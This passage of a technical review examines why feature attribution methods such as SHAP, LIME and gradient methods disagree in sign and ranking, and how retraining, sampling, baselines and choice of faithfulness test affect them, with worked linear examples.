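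Krishna and colleagues turned these views into measures. Each takes the k features with the largest attributions in each explanation, ignoring sign:

- Feature agreement is the number of features on both lists, divided by k.
- Sign agreement is the number of features on both lists with the same sign, divided by k.
- Signed rank agreement is the number of features on both lists with the same sign and the same rank, divided by k.

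Suppose one method's top three reasons for a loan applicant's predicted default are late payments (+1.5), card balances (+0.8) and length of credit history (−0.6). Another method's top three are late payments (+0.9), length of credit history (+0.7) and recent inquiries (+0.4). Two features appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only late payments have the same sign on both lists, so sign agreement is 1/3. Late payments rank first on both lists, so signed rank agreement is also 1/3.

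Sign agreement can be low even when no signs conflict. If the second list were late payments (+0.9), recent inquiries (+0.7) and income (−0.4), sign agreement would still be 1/3, but no shared feature would have opposite signs in the two lists. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement distinguishes the two cases by giving the fraction of shared features that have the same sign. This fraction is 1/2 for the original pair of lists and 1 for the new pair.

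Chance agreement also depends on the number of features. If two methods ranked seven features and assigned their signs at random, the expected top-five scores would be 0.71 for feature agreement, 0.36 for sign agreement and 0.07 for signed rank agreement. Signed rank agreement is especially strict. It falls to zero if a second method puts one new feature at the top of its list and moves every other feature down a place, even if all the shared features keep their signs.

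Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, the slope, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their tabular datasets were the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, with seven features, and a German credit dataset with 20. On both, they found that disagreement between methods was "similar or stronger" for a neural network compared with logistic regression, across their measures and list lengths.

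They explain this by arguing that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods make different errors. The experiment is weak evidence for this. The networks were slightly less accurate than the logistic regressions, at 73% against 75% on COMPAS and 64% against 65% on German credit, so the extra complexity did not improve their predictions. The networks were also small, with three hidden layers, so the results provide little evidence about today's much larger models.

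Text and images gave very different results. For a news classifier, rank agreement and signed rank agreement on the top 11 words were mostly below 0.1. These values are low, but random rankings of a typical 44-word text would give a rank agreement of only 0.02. For an image classifier with whole image regions as features, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92, so about 97% of the top regions they shared had the same sign. With single pixels as features, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

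Krishna and colleagues compared four tabular datasets with 7 to 128 features and found that disagreement between methods did not change drastically overall as the number of features increased. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the dataset with 128 features.

In a second group of 25 practitioners, 14 said they had seen methods disagree in their work. Half of those 14 chose a method by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite or the most recent one, and about a third had no clear way to decide.

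### Why methods disagree

The logit of a logistic regression needs no approximation, and the main contribution methods give identical results on it when they share a baseline. Any disagreement must then come from comparing slopes with contributions, from using different baselines or outputs, or from sampling error. Sampling error is the least likely of these, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much.

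This account fits the results on COMPAS, where only methods that measure the same kind of thing agreed. The slope agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. The slope disagreed strongly with both gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Koenen and Wright tested this idea on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. They trained hundreds of neural networks and calculated the correlation between each feature's true effects and its attributions across 1,000 test cases. The correlations were scattered around zero for slopes of continuous features but high for contributions measured against the feature means or a background set. The methods for computing these contributions gave very similar results. Koenen and Wright concluded from this that most of the disagreement comes from different baselines.

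Slopes were much better at identifying which features matter than at measuring their contributions. When only half of 20 features had any effect, ranking features by the size of their slopes separated the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly for linear effects.

High correlations don't guarantee matching signs, because correlation ignores any constant added to the attributions. For example, a feature x with a weight of 1, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 contributes x against a baseline of zero and x − 2 against a baseline of the mean. These two contributions have a correlation of exactly 1, but their signs differ whenever x is between 0 and 2, which is 48% of cases if x is normally distributed.

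Koenen and Wright's simulations also left out interactions and correlated features, both of which can reverse signs even when the baselines match.

Even in a linear classifier, two attribution methods can give the same feature opposite signs if features are correlated and the methods treat absent features differently. Interventional SHAP fills in absent features with background values regardless of the other features, while conditional SHAP fills in values that fit them. Suppose the logit is 2a − b, where a and b are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. At a = b = 1, interventional SHAP gives b a contribution of −1, while conditional SHAP gives it +0.35.

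For conditional SHAP, the expected value of a is 0.9 when b = 1, so adding b first raises the expected logit from 0 to 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If only a = 1 is known, the expected logit is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and adding b lowers it to 1, a change of −0.1. The average of +0.8 and −0.1 is +0.35, so b now has a positive contribution. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a feature with a purely linear effect gets a nonlinear attribution because it is correlated with another feature. Its method looks for regions of the feature space where different explanations agree, much like splitting inputs into groups with a steady sign.

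Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct until the analyst has stated the assumptions behind each. Before comparing signs, an analyst should at least use the same output, baseline and treatment of absent features for both methods. If two estimates of the same quantity still differ in sign, the cause is estimation error or a bug. If an exact slope and an exact contribution differ in sign after accounting for whether the feature is above or below its baseline, the feature's effect changes somewhere between the baseline and the input.

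Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence when the methods estimate the same quantity. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on credit and weather data and treats agreement between them as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. The three methods sometimes gave different directions for the same range of a feature's values. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both estimate SHAP values, so when they agree with each other but not with LIME, counting them as two separate methods overstates the evidence.

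### Testing SHAP against logistic weights

Potyka and colleagues tested several attribution methods on logistic regression, where the weights show the true direction of each feature's effect. They used three datasets: medical measurements for predicting diabetes, image measurements for detecting forged banknotes, and cell measurements for diagnosing breast tumours. For each test input, they calculated the rank correlation between the features' signed weights and signed attributions, then averaged the correlations over inputs.

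| Dataset | Slope | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

They concluded that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all. For one patient in the diabetes data, for example, body mass index had a weight of +2.855 but a SHAP value of −0.006.

Correct SHAP values could produce that result, because a patient whose body mass index is below the background average should get a negative contribution from a positive weight. The calculation was for probabilities, which changes the sizes of the values but usually not this pattern.

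Exact SHAP values would have about the same low correlations with the weights as those in the table. For the logit 2a − b, with both features standardised and the baseline at their means, an input one standard deviation above the mean on both features has contributions of +2 and −1, in the same order as the weights. An input one standard deviation below the mean on both has contributions of −2 and +1, in the opposite order. The rank correlations with the weights are +1 and −1, which average 0.

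Potyka and colleagues suggest that SHAP does worse on continuous features because it relies on sampling. Sampling feature sets probably doesn't explain the banknote result, because four features have only 16 possible sets and a program can try them all. The published test can't distinguish a correct SHAP program from a broken one. A fairer test would compare each SHAP value on the logit with w(x − m), where m is the feature's mean in the background data. A low correlation in that test would be a real failure.

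LIME did well because it was estimating slopes. For tables of numbers, it can vary each feature around its value and fit a linear model to the results, with coefficients that approximate slopes. LIME for text removes words instead, so it measures something closer to contributions.

Potyka and colleagues repeated the comparison on neural networks with five hidden layers, using the slope as the reference because a network has no fixed weight for each feature. Average correlations with the slope were 0.84 to 0.94 for LIME and 0.26 to 0.30 for SHAP. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that whether an attribution should represent the slope is a philosophical question. The slope is the right measure for someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature rose slightly, and these results are a good reason not to use SHAP for that purpose.

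Even in a logistic regression, a feature with a large weight gets a contribution of zero whenever its value equals the baseline. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

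## Retraining the classifier and comparing the attributions

A lender that explains the same decision twice may get different attributions, even if the applicant's data haven't changed. The estimator may have drawn different random samples. The lender may also have retrained the model with a new seed, retrained it on newer data, or replaced a logistic regression with a neural network. Each cause has its own remedy, so an analyst should measure the effect of each separately.

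### Changing one thing at a time

The analyst picks a set of test inputs, a background set and an output to explain, and keeps them fixed except when testing the estimator's own sampling. The analyst then changes one source of variation, recomputes the attributions and compares them with the originals for each input. For most purposes, it is enough to measure the share of attributions that change sign and the share of inputs whose top three features change.

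Some disagreement would occur anyway, so each measure needs a reference value.

| What changes | What stays the same | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator's random draws | The fitted model | 0, the result for an exact calculation |
| The random seed | The training data and the model class | The disagreement from the estimator alone |
| The training sample | The seed and the model class | The disagreement from the seed alone |
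| The model class | The training data and the estimator | The disagreement between two models of the same class |

If retraining on new data flips the sign of 12% of the attributions and changing only the random seed flips 11%, little of the change is due to the new data. For comparison, signs assigned at random would differ between two runs half the time.

Some software computes attributions for whichever class the model predicts. In a binary classifier, this reverses every sign when a case's probability for one class moves from 49% to 51%. Explaining the logit of the same class every time avoids this.

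A few retrained models aren't enough to establish the sign of a feature's attribution. If the sign is random in each model, with positive and negative equally likely, three models will all give the same sign 25% of the time, five models about 6% and ten models 0.2%. With thousands of features, some will likely have the same sign in all ten models by chance.

Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings were less stable when the data split changed between models. They trained 50 gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, on breast tumour data with 30 features. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. When each seed had its own split into training and test data, 162 of the 435 pairs (37%) were unstable, compared with 102 (23%) when all the models shared one split. They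 attributed the difference to the changing test set, but sharing one split also fixed the training rows, so some of the difference may come from the training sample.

### The estimator's sampling

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP values change when the model stays the same. They trained five kinds of model on four datasets and ran Kernel SHAP five times on each test input, each time with a new background set of 100 rows. They chose 100 because the official SHAP tutorials widely use that number. The five runs gave ten pairs to compare for each input.

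Some of the least stable explanations came from a transformer network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. The most important feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. With the same kind of network, it differed far less often on two smaller datasets, German Credit (4.4%) and Diabetes (5.9%), although the top three features still changed in 28% and 30% of pairs.

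A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. For one German Credit applicant, the network gave a 94% probability of bad credit, yet no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The published attribution ranges for six of the applicant's features are all above zero, which suggests that these features changed order but not sign. This applicant was unusual, because for the median applicant in that dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

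Hwang and colleagues also calculated the distance between the two lists of attributions in each pair, and almost no pair exceeded their threshold. However, the distance can be small even when the top-ranked features are completely different. Suppose six features have attributions of 0.050, 0.049, 0.048, 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045 in one run, and the same values in reverse order in another. The distance is only 0.008, but the top three features in one run are the bottom three in the other.

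The contrast between the two measures is partly due to their thresholds, however. For distances, Hwang and colleagues simulated independent explanations that each divide a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. With ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. The average explanation in the credit data was within about 0.01 of the one computed with the full training set, so it had almost no chance of exceeding that threshold. For rankings, they simulated small shuffles of a shared order, which gave a threshold so low that replacing a single top-three feature exceeds it. The raw frequencies, such as the 42.9%, are better evidence because they don't depend on either threshold.

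With ten features, Kernel SHAP can evaluate all 1,024 feature sets, so the variation in the credit data comes from the choice of background rows. Each run compares the borrower with a slightly different group of people. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows removed almost all the variation. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with all 790 training rows for most ways of choosing the background, because the software evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of 16 features.

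Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster centres also made the runs nearly identical. But on the credit data, the top three features in these stable explanations differed from the full-background result in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

Hwang and colleagues didn't test logistic regression or count sign changes, but we can calculate how often signs would change for that model. In the formula w(x − m), only the background mean m changes between runs. If the feature is normally distributed and each run draws 100 background rows, its SHAP value changes sign between two runs for about 4.5% of inputs, mostly those close to the mean. With 1,000 rows, this falls to 1.4%. Using the mean of the whole training set removes this noise with no drawback.

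### The random seed

Retraining can change a neural network's attributions far more than the estimator does. Caraker and colleagues explained one network 20 times with different background sets of 50 rows, and 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order. With 20 retrained networks, 87% did. (The retrained networks may also have had different training and test rows, since a new split for each seed was the default in these experiments.)

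That comparison ranked features by their average importance over many inputs, and averaging cancels some of the estimator's noise. For individual predictions, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than the estimator did on their two small datasets, but less on the two large ones, which had about 36,000 training rows each. A developer with plenty of data may therefore reduce disagreement more by using a larger background set than by choosing a model that changes less when retrained.

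*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that classifiers can agree on every label and still have unrelated slopes. For any binary classifier and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the slopes of g, except in an arbitrarily narrow strip around the decision boundary.

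The construction works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into regions that the first classifier labels positive and regions that it labels negative.
2. In each positive region, add a constant to g that is large enough to make it positive everywhere. In each negative region, subtract a constant that makes it negative everywhere. Constants don't affect slopes.
3. The pieces now have a gap between them at each boundary. To close it, multiply the function inside the strip by a factor that falls from 1 at the strip's edge to 0 at the boundary.

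For example, suppose a classifier has the logit x, for x between −1 and 1, and labels an input positive when x is above 0. Let g be −x. The new logit is 1.1 − x when x is positive and −1.1 − x when x is negative, except in a narrow strip around 0, where it rises steeply from about −1.1 to about 1.1. The two classifiers give the same labels, but outside the strip the original logit has a slope of +1 and the new one has a slope of −1.

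The theorem has three limits that matter for attributions. First, the two classifiers give the same labels but not the same probabilities. In the example, the first classifier gives x = 1 a probability of 73% and the second gives it 52%. If two classifiers gave every input the same probability, their slopes would match too. Second, the theorem is about slopes, and contributions can be more consistent. From a baseline of −1 to an input of 1, the contribution of x is +2 in the first classifier and +0.2 in the second, so both are positive. Third, the second classifier generally has to be nonlinear. If two logistic regressions give the same label to every possible input, and both labels occur, they have the same decision boundary, so their weights differ only by a positive factor and have the same signs.

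Training might never produce such a contrived network, so Black and colleagues also compared networks they had trained normally. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and another 500 with one training row changed. They drew 24 networks from each group and compared the slopes for every test input across all 276 pairs. As a reference, they compared the slopes for different inputs within the same network. The table gives the share of the top five features that two explanations had in common. Its reference values come from the networks with different seeds.

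| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, new seed | Same input, one training row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure recordings | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On the seizure data, two networks' top features for the same recording overlapped no more than one network's top features for two different recordings, even though such networks were about 97% accurate. On German Credit, two networks shared fewer than 1.4 of their top five features on average. Two random lists would share about 0.4, since the encoded data had 61 features. Results were much steadier on the other three datasets, so neural network attributions are often, but not always, highly unstable.

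Black and colleagues' reference value suits networks but not linear models. In a logistic regression, the slopes of the logit are the same for every input, so any two inputs share all five top features, and no retrained model could exceed that overlap. A network can also compare well with this reference simply because its slopes vary a lot between inputs.

A plot of one German Credit applicant's attributions shows some features with opposite signs in different retrained networks. Black and colleagues point this out but don't report how often it happens.

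### The training sample

Changing one training row had little effect on the top features for three of the five datasets. On German Credit, with about 700 training rows, it replaced about half of the top five. The information in that one borrower's record may not account for the whole effect, because removing a row can also change which rows share a training batch, and small differences like that can grow during training.

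Retraining on a new sample is a harsher test. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used this test to compare logistic regression with neural networks. They measured the stability of individual predictions, so their results are not direct evidence about attributions. The clinical data came from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. Miller and Blume trained each model 100 times on 500 or 5,000 patients and predicted the risk of death for 10,000 others. In one condition they drew a new training sample for each run, and in another they changed only the seed.

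The logistic regression and the network performed about equally well overall, but the network's predictions for individual patients varied more in every condition. Most of the extra variation was among high-risk patients. The decision threshold was a risk of about 7%, so a shift from, say, 30% to 50% would not have changed the decision.

Miller and Blume give exact figures for simulated data with five features. For each simulated person, they calculated the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the 100 predicted risks. These are the average widths for people with a true risk of 40% to 50%, in percentage points:

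| Model | New seed, 500 rows | New data, 500 rows | New seed, 5,000 rows | New data, 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 0 | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 8.3 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 13.7 | 49.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |

The zeros follow from strict convexity when the solver converges. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of rows, gave different predictions with each seed, so it had evidently stopped short of the best fit or kept moving around it. If a logistic regression's weights depend on the seed, a developer can fix this by changing the solver, but that option isn't available for a network.

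Miller and Blume describe changing the seed as having an effect on the networks comparable to resampling the training data. The table supports this only loosely. Changing only the seed produced a range about a quarter as wide as new data did with 500 rows, and about 60% as wide with 5,000 rows. The simulation also favoured logistic regression, because a logistic model generated the data and the network's extra flexibility was of little use.

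The gap between the models was smaller for decisions than for probabilities. When retrained on new samples of 500 rows, two logistic regressions gave opposite decisions for 30% of the people in this risk group, and two of the larger networks for 40%.

With a complete method such as SHAP, if the prediction changes and the baseline output doesn't, at least one contribution must change. But contributions can also change when the prediction doesn't, as with the classifiers 2a − b and −a + 2b in the introduction, so for a logistic regression it is better to check the weights directly with the bootstrap.

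### The model class

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) tested whether different kinds of model give the same explanation when they make the same prediction. The study trained logistic regression and four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) on 24 datasets with three seeds each. It used only test inputs that all five models labelled alike, about 68% of the total. For each input, it calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models, giving 93,510 comparisons.

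The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. The top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, though this figure covers only 20 of the datasets.

On a dataset of adults' incomes, the explanations for XGBoost mostly featured marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression mostly featured education, sex and age. A fairness auditor who read only the XGBoost explanations would miss that sex was prominent in those for logistic regression, even for people to whom both models gave the same label.

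These results show that explanations differ greatly between deployed models, but they are weaker evidence that model class causes the difference. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP, with 1,000 samples, for logistic regression, so every tree-linear comparison also changed the estimator. Some datasets had hundreds of features, up to 856, for which 1,000 samples is few. Agreement between trees and logistic regression fell to 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features, and Kernel SHAP's sampling error could explain part of the fall. A control for estimator noise reran only TreeSHAP, which is deterministic, so it did not measure this error. When the study used LIME for both kinds of model on five datasets, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear agreement shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

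In a second experiment, on identical data splits, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. This does not rule out the seed as a source of instability, because the two XGBoost models were probably identical. The study used default settings, under which XGBoost uses all the rows and features for every tree, so the seed has nothing to change. When Caraker and colleagues made each tree use a random 80% of the rows, changing the seed left 23% of feature pairs unstable, as described above.

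The study's comparison with neural networks also weakens its claim about model class:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 |
| Neural network and tree-based | 0.509 |
| Linear and neural network | 0.509 |

The attributions from two neural networks agreed hardly more than those from a network and a tree-based model. So for networks, switching to another model class adds little to the disagreement that retraining already causes.

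Thackshanaramana B also offers a proof that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data whenever features interact. A model's SHAP values depend only on its outputs and the distribution of the data, and from this B concludes that two tree-based models with equivalent predictions converge on the same SHAP values. By the same reasoning, a tree and a linear model with identical outputs would also converge. Any lasting gap must therefore come from differences in their outputs, which can remain even when the labels match, because a label of "high risk" can come from a probability of 51% or 99%.

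Comparing several models is still a practical way to find predictions whose explanations depend on the choice of model. A fifth model agreed with the other four 89% of the time when their average correlation was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5.

### Images and other inputs with many features

Each source of variation can have a larger effect when there are more features. Hwang and colleagues tested Kernel SHAP on heart-rhythm data with 278 features and 420 patients, again with a fixed model and 100 background rows. The software kept only ten features with nonzero attributions in each explanation. Two runs typically shared about five of the ten, had different leading features 34% to 38% of the time and had different top-three features about 80% of the time. Because so few features are kept, many have an attribution of zero in one run and a nonzero one in the next, a change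 that a count of sign reversals would miss.

For images, Black and colleagues compared slopes using a score for visual similarity, where 1 means identical. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, attribution maps of the same picture from two retrained networks scored 0.25. Maps of different pictures from the same network scored 0.50, so the choice of network affected the map more than the choice of picture did. On images of bowel tissue, the scores were 0.82 for retrained networks and 0.18 for different pictures. Those networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably explains much of their agreement. Changing a random seed that affects only the last stage of training is a much milder test than changing one that sets every weight.

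Caraker and colleagues found that 68% of strongly correlated feature pairs were unstable with 100 features, 71% with 200 and 84% with 500. Such pairs made up only 2% of all pairs in the largest test, so the result doesn't mean that 84% of a typical ranking is unreliable.

### Why one ranking can't fit every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues proved that no single ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) if retraining can reverse the order of two features.

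Suppose retraining can produce one model in which income is more important than debt ratio, and another in which debt ratio is more important. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, where debt ratio is more important, so it isn't faithful to that model. A stable ranking that puts debt ratio first is likewise unfaithful to the first model.

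The result depends mostly on the assumption about the two models, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a fitted model gives another model with the same expected loss and the opposite order. Strong correlation alone does not make features interchangeable. In the breast tumour data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places 48% of the time, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

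The assumption also fails if training always returns the same model, as logistic regression does when it is trained to convergence on fixed data. The theorem therefore does not apply to logistic regression when only the seed changes, but it can apply when the training sample changes.

In the survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Caraker and colleagues think the true share is higher, because the chance of detecting instability at the 10% threshold was only 32%. But the 68% could also be too high. If the survey used a new data split for each seed, as their experiments did by default, some of the instability came from the changes in data.

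To find pairs of features whose order of importance is unstable, Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models and dividing the average difference in importance between the two features by its standard error. They consider the order reliable if the result is at least 1.96. A result that high means the average difference is probably not zero, but a single retrained model can still reverse the order. By their formula, a result of 1.96 from 25 models corresponds to a flip rate of about 35%. On the breast tumour data, the test flagged only 47 of the 162 unstable pairs, and no stable ones. Counting how often the order flips is simpler, measures the risk directly, and also works for signs.

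The theorem is about rankings of importances that are never negative, so it doesn't cover signs. Two models with weights (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) rank their features in opposite orders, but all four weights are positive. The same proof gives an equivalent result for signs. If a feature's attribution is positive in one retrained model and negative in another, no single published sign is right for both.

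However, collinearity alone doesn't guarantee that two such models exist for signs. Swapping two interchangeable features reverses their ranking whenever their importances differ, but it changes their signs only if the signs were opposite, as when 2a − b becomes −a + 2b. A lender can rule out a sign change by requiring the score to rise with both features. Retraining may still change which feature comes first in a refusal letter, but it can't make either feature's slope negative.

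## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the classifier

Analysts usually test whether an attribution is faithful by changing some features, running the classifier again and comparing the new output with what the attribution implies. Most tests replace features with their baseline values, which researchers call removing them. The same attribution can pass one test and fail another. We can see why with a linear classifier, where we know the correct attributions in advance.

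### A linear classifier as a test case

Replacing one feature with its baseline value lowers a linear classifier's logit by exactly that feature's contribution, w(x − baseline). Suppose x1, x2 and x3 have weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the input is (0.1, 2, 3) and the baseline is zero. The contributions are 0.2, −2 and 1.5, so the logit is −0.3. An analyst could remove the features in descending order of weight size, signed contribution or contribution size. The first order starts with x1 and changes the logit to −0.5, the second starts with x3 and changes it to −1.8, and the third starts with x2 and changes it to +1.7.

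| Order of removal, highest first | Features in order | Logit after one removal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | x1, x2, x3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Signed contribution | x3, x1, x2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Size of contribution | x2, x3, x1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

All three orders come from exact attributions, but they suit different tests. If the test measures how fast the logit falls, the signed order does best because it always removes the largest remaining signed contribution. If the test measures the size of the change in either direction, the order by contribution size does best after one removal, with a change of 2.0. It does worst after two, with a change of only 0.5, because x2 and x3 push the logit in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel. The order by weight starts badly because it removes x1 first. The weight of 2 is correct, but removal measures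 contributions, and x1 contributes only 0.2 because it is close to its baseline.

The test and the attribution have to use the same class. Many tests track the score of the predicted class, which in this example is the negative class, because the positive class has a probability of 43%. The log-odds of the negative class are +0.3. Every contribution to that score has the opposite sign to its contribution to the positive class's score, so the signed order would start with x2.

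### Removing features in order

A deletion curve shows how the output changes as the analyst removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. An insertion curve starts from the baseline, or from a blurred copy of an image, and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

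If we approximate each area in the linear example by the average logit over the curve's four points, the combined score is 1.75 for signed contributions, −0.65 for weight size and −1.10 for contribution size. The contributions are exact in both cases, but they get the best score with their signs and the worst without them.

The score also depends on what replaces the removed features, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* evaluates each ranking with two kinds of replacement. A developer can also search for the ranking that gives the best areas. Cai and colleagues relay the objection that this search finds the order that changes the output most, which need not reflect how the model works.

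Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from the text benchmark *ERASER* (2019), test one selected set of features instead of a whole ranking. If s is the probability of the predicted class and R is the set of selected words, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

To test an attribution, the analyst usually selects the k highest-ranked words. A high comprehensiveness score means the prediction depends on these words. A low sufficiency score means they are enough to support the prediction without the rest of the text. Shanklin and colleagues describe a version of the test that averages over selections from the top 1% to the top 50%, so the result doesn't depend on a single k.

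### Comparing predicted changes with measured ones

Tests based on rankings use only the order of the attributions, but other tests use their values. One of these is sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced in 2017. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of n features, removing the set lowers the output by the sum of those features' attributions. Completeness is the special case in which n is the total number of features.

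Interactions between features make it impossible to satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. For the logit a + b − 3ab at a = 1, b = 0.5, with a baseline of zero, sensitivity-1 requires attributions of −0.5 for a and −1 for b, which sum to −1.5, but sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 0. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only when the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

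They therefore measured how close each method came. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the sum of the attributions and the measured change in output. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n, which suggests that the network was nearly linear. For Inception V3, a much larger image network, they reported that every gradient-based method predicted the signs of attributions with low accuracy. That finding is from 2017 and concerns single pixels in one network, so it doesn't give an error rate for current models.

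Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, measures the squared error of the predicted changes. It is the average, over random changes I, of

(φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²,

where φ · I is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. The formula treats attributions as slopes, so an analyst who wants to test contributions must first divide each one by the feature's distance from its baseline. For x1 in the linear example, 0.2/0.1 gives back the weight of 2.

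The choice of random changes to the input can determine which method has the lower infidelity. For a + b − 3ab at the same input, if the test resets one feature at a time, the slopes (−0.5 and −2) predict every change in the output exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while that of SHAP values is 0.56. If the test resets both features together, the infidelity is 0 for SHAP values and 2.25 for the slopes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of input change.

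Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model for which three tests each rank a different explanation best. The model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores in the table use the two highest-ranked features.

| Attributions of the four features | Infidelity for single removals (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
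|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions in the top row match every single-feature effect exactly but do worst on the other two tests. The first feature matters a lot when the other three are present, but when only the second is present with it, the score is 1. The model is monotone in every feature, so the disagreement between the tests isn't caused by effects that change direction.

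### Which tests can detect a wrong sign

Suppose a faulty program adds 3 to every attribution in the linear example, giving 3.2, 1 and 4.5. The attribution of x2 now has the wrong sign, but the ranking is the same, so the deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores don't change. A correlation over sets of a fixed size doesn't change either, because the error adds the same amount to every sum. Infidelity detects the error because it compares the predicted change in the classifier's output with the measured change.

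| Test | What it uses from the attributions | What it measures in the output | Can it detect a wrong sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | order | signed change | only if the error changes the order |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | top k features | signed change | only if the error changes the top k |
| Prediction gap | top k features | size of the change | only if the error changes the top k |
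| Sensitivity-n, by correlation | values | signed change | not if every attribution shifts equally |
| Infidelity | values | signed change | yes |

Shanklin and colleagues include the prediction gap in their comparison. It is the average absolute change in the prediction when the analyst adds noise to the top features. Because the change is absolute, a feature that lowers the score counts as much as one that raises it.

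Ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions discards even more information, because reversing any or all of the signs would not change the result. Sarpong and Commey describe removal tests as ranking features this way. They also point out that some evaluations check whether the attributions add up to the difference in output, a test that every complete method passes automatically.

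A direct way to test directional faithfulness is to change one feature at a time and count how often the attribution's sign matches the direction in which the output moves. For slopes, the change should be small, as in the local version of Potyka and colleagues' qualitative faithfulness. For single-feature removal, the feature is reset to its baseline. Correctly calculated SHAP values can fail the removal test, since feature a in the example above has a SHAP value of +0.25 but a removal effect of −0.5. Analysts should report this count separately from any importance score, because Xie and Al-Moubayed found that a method can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

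### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

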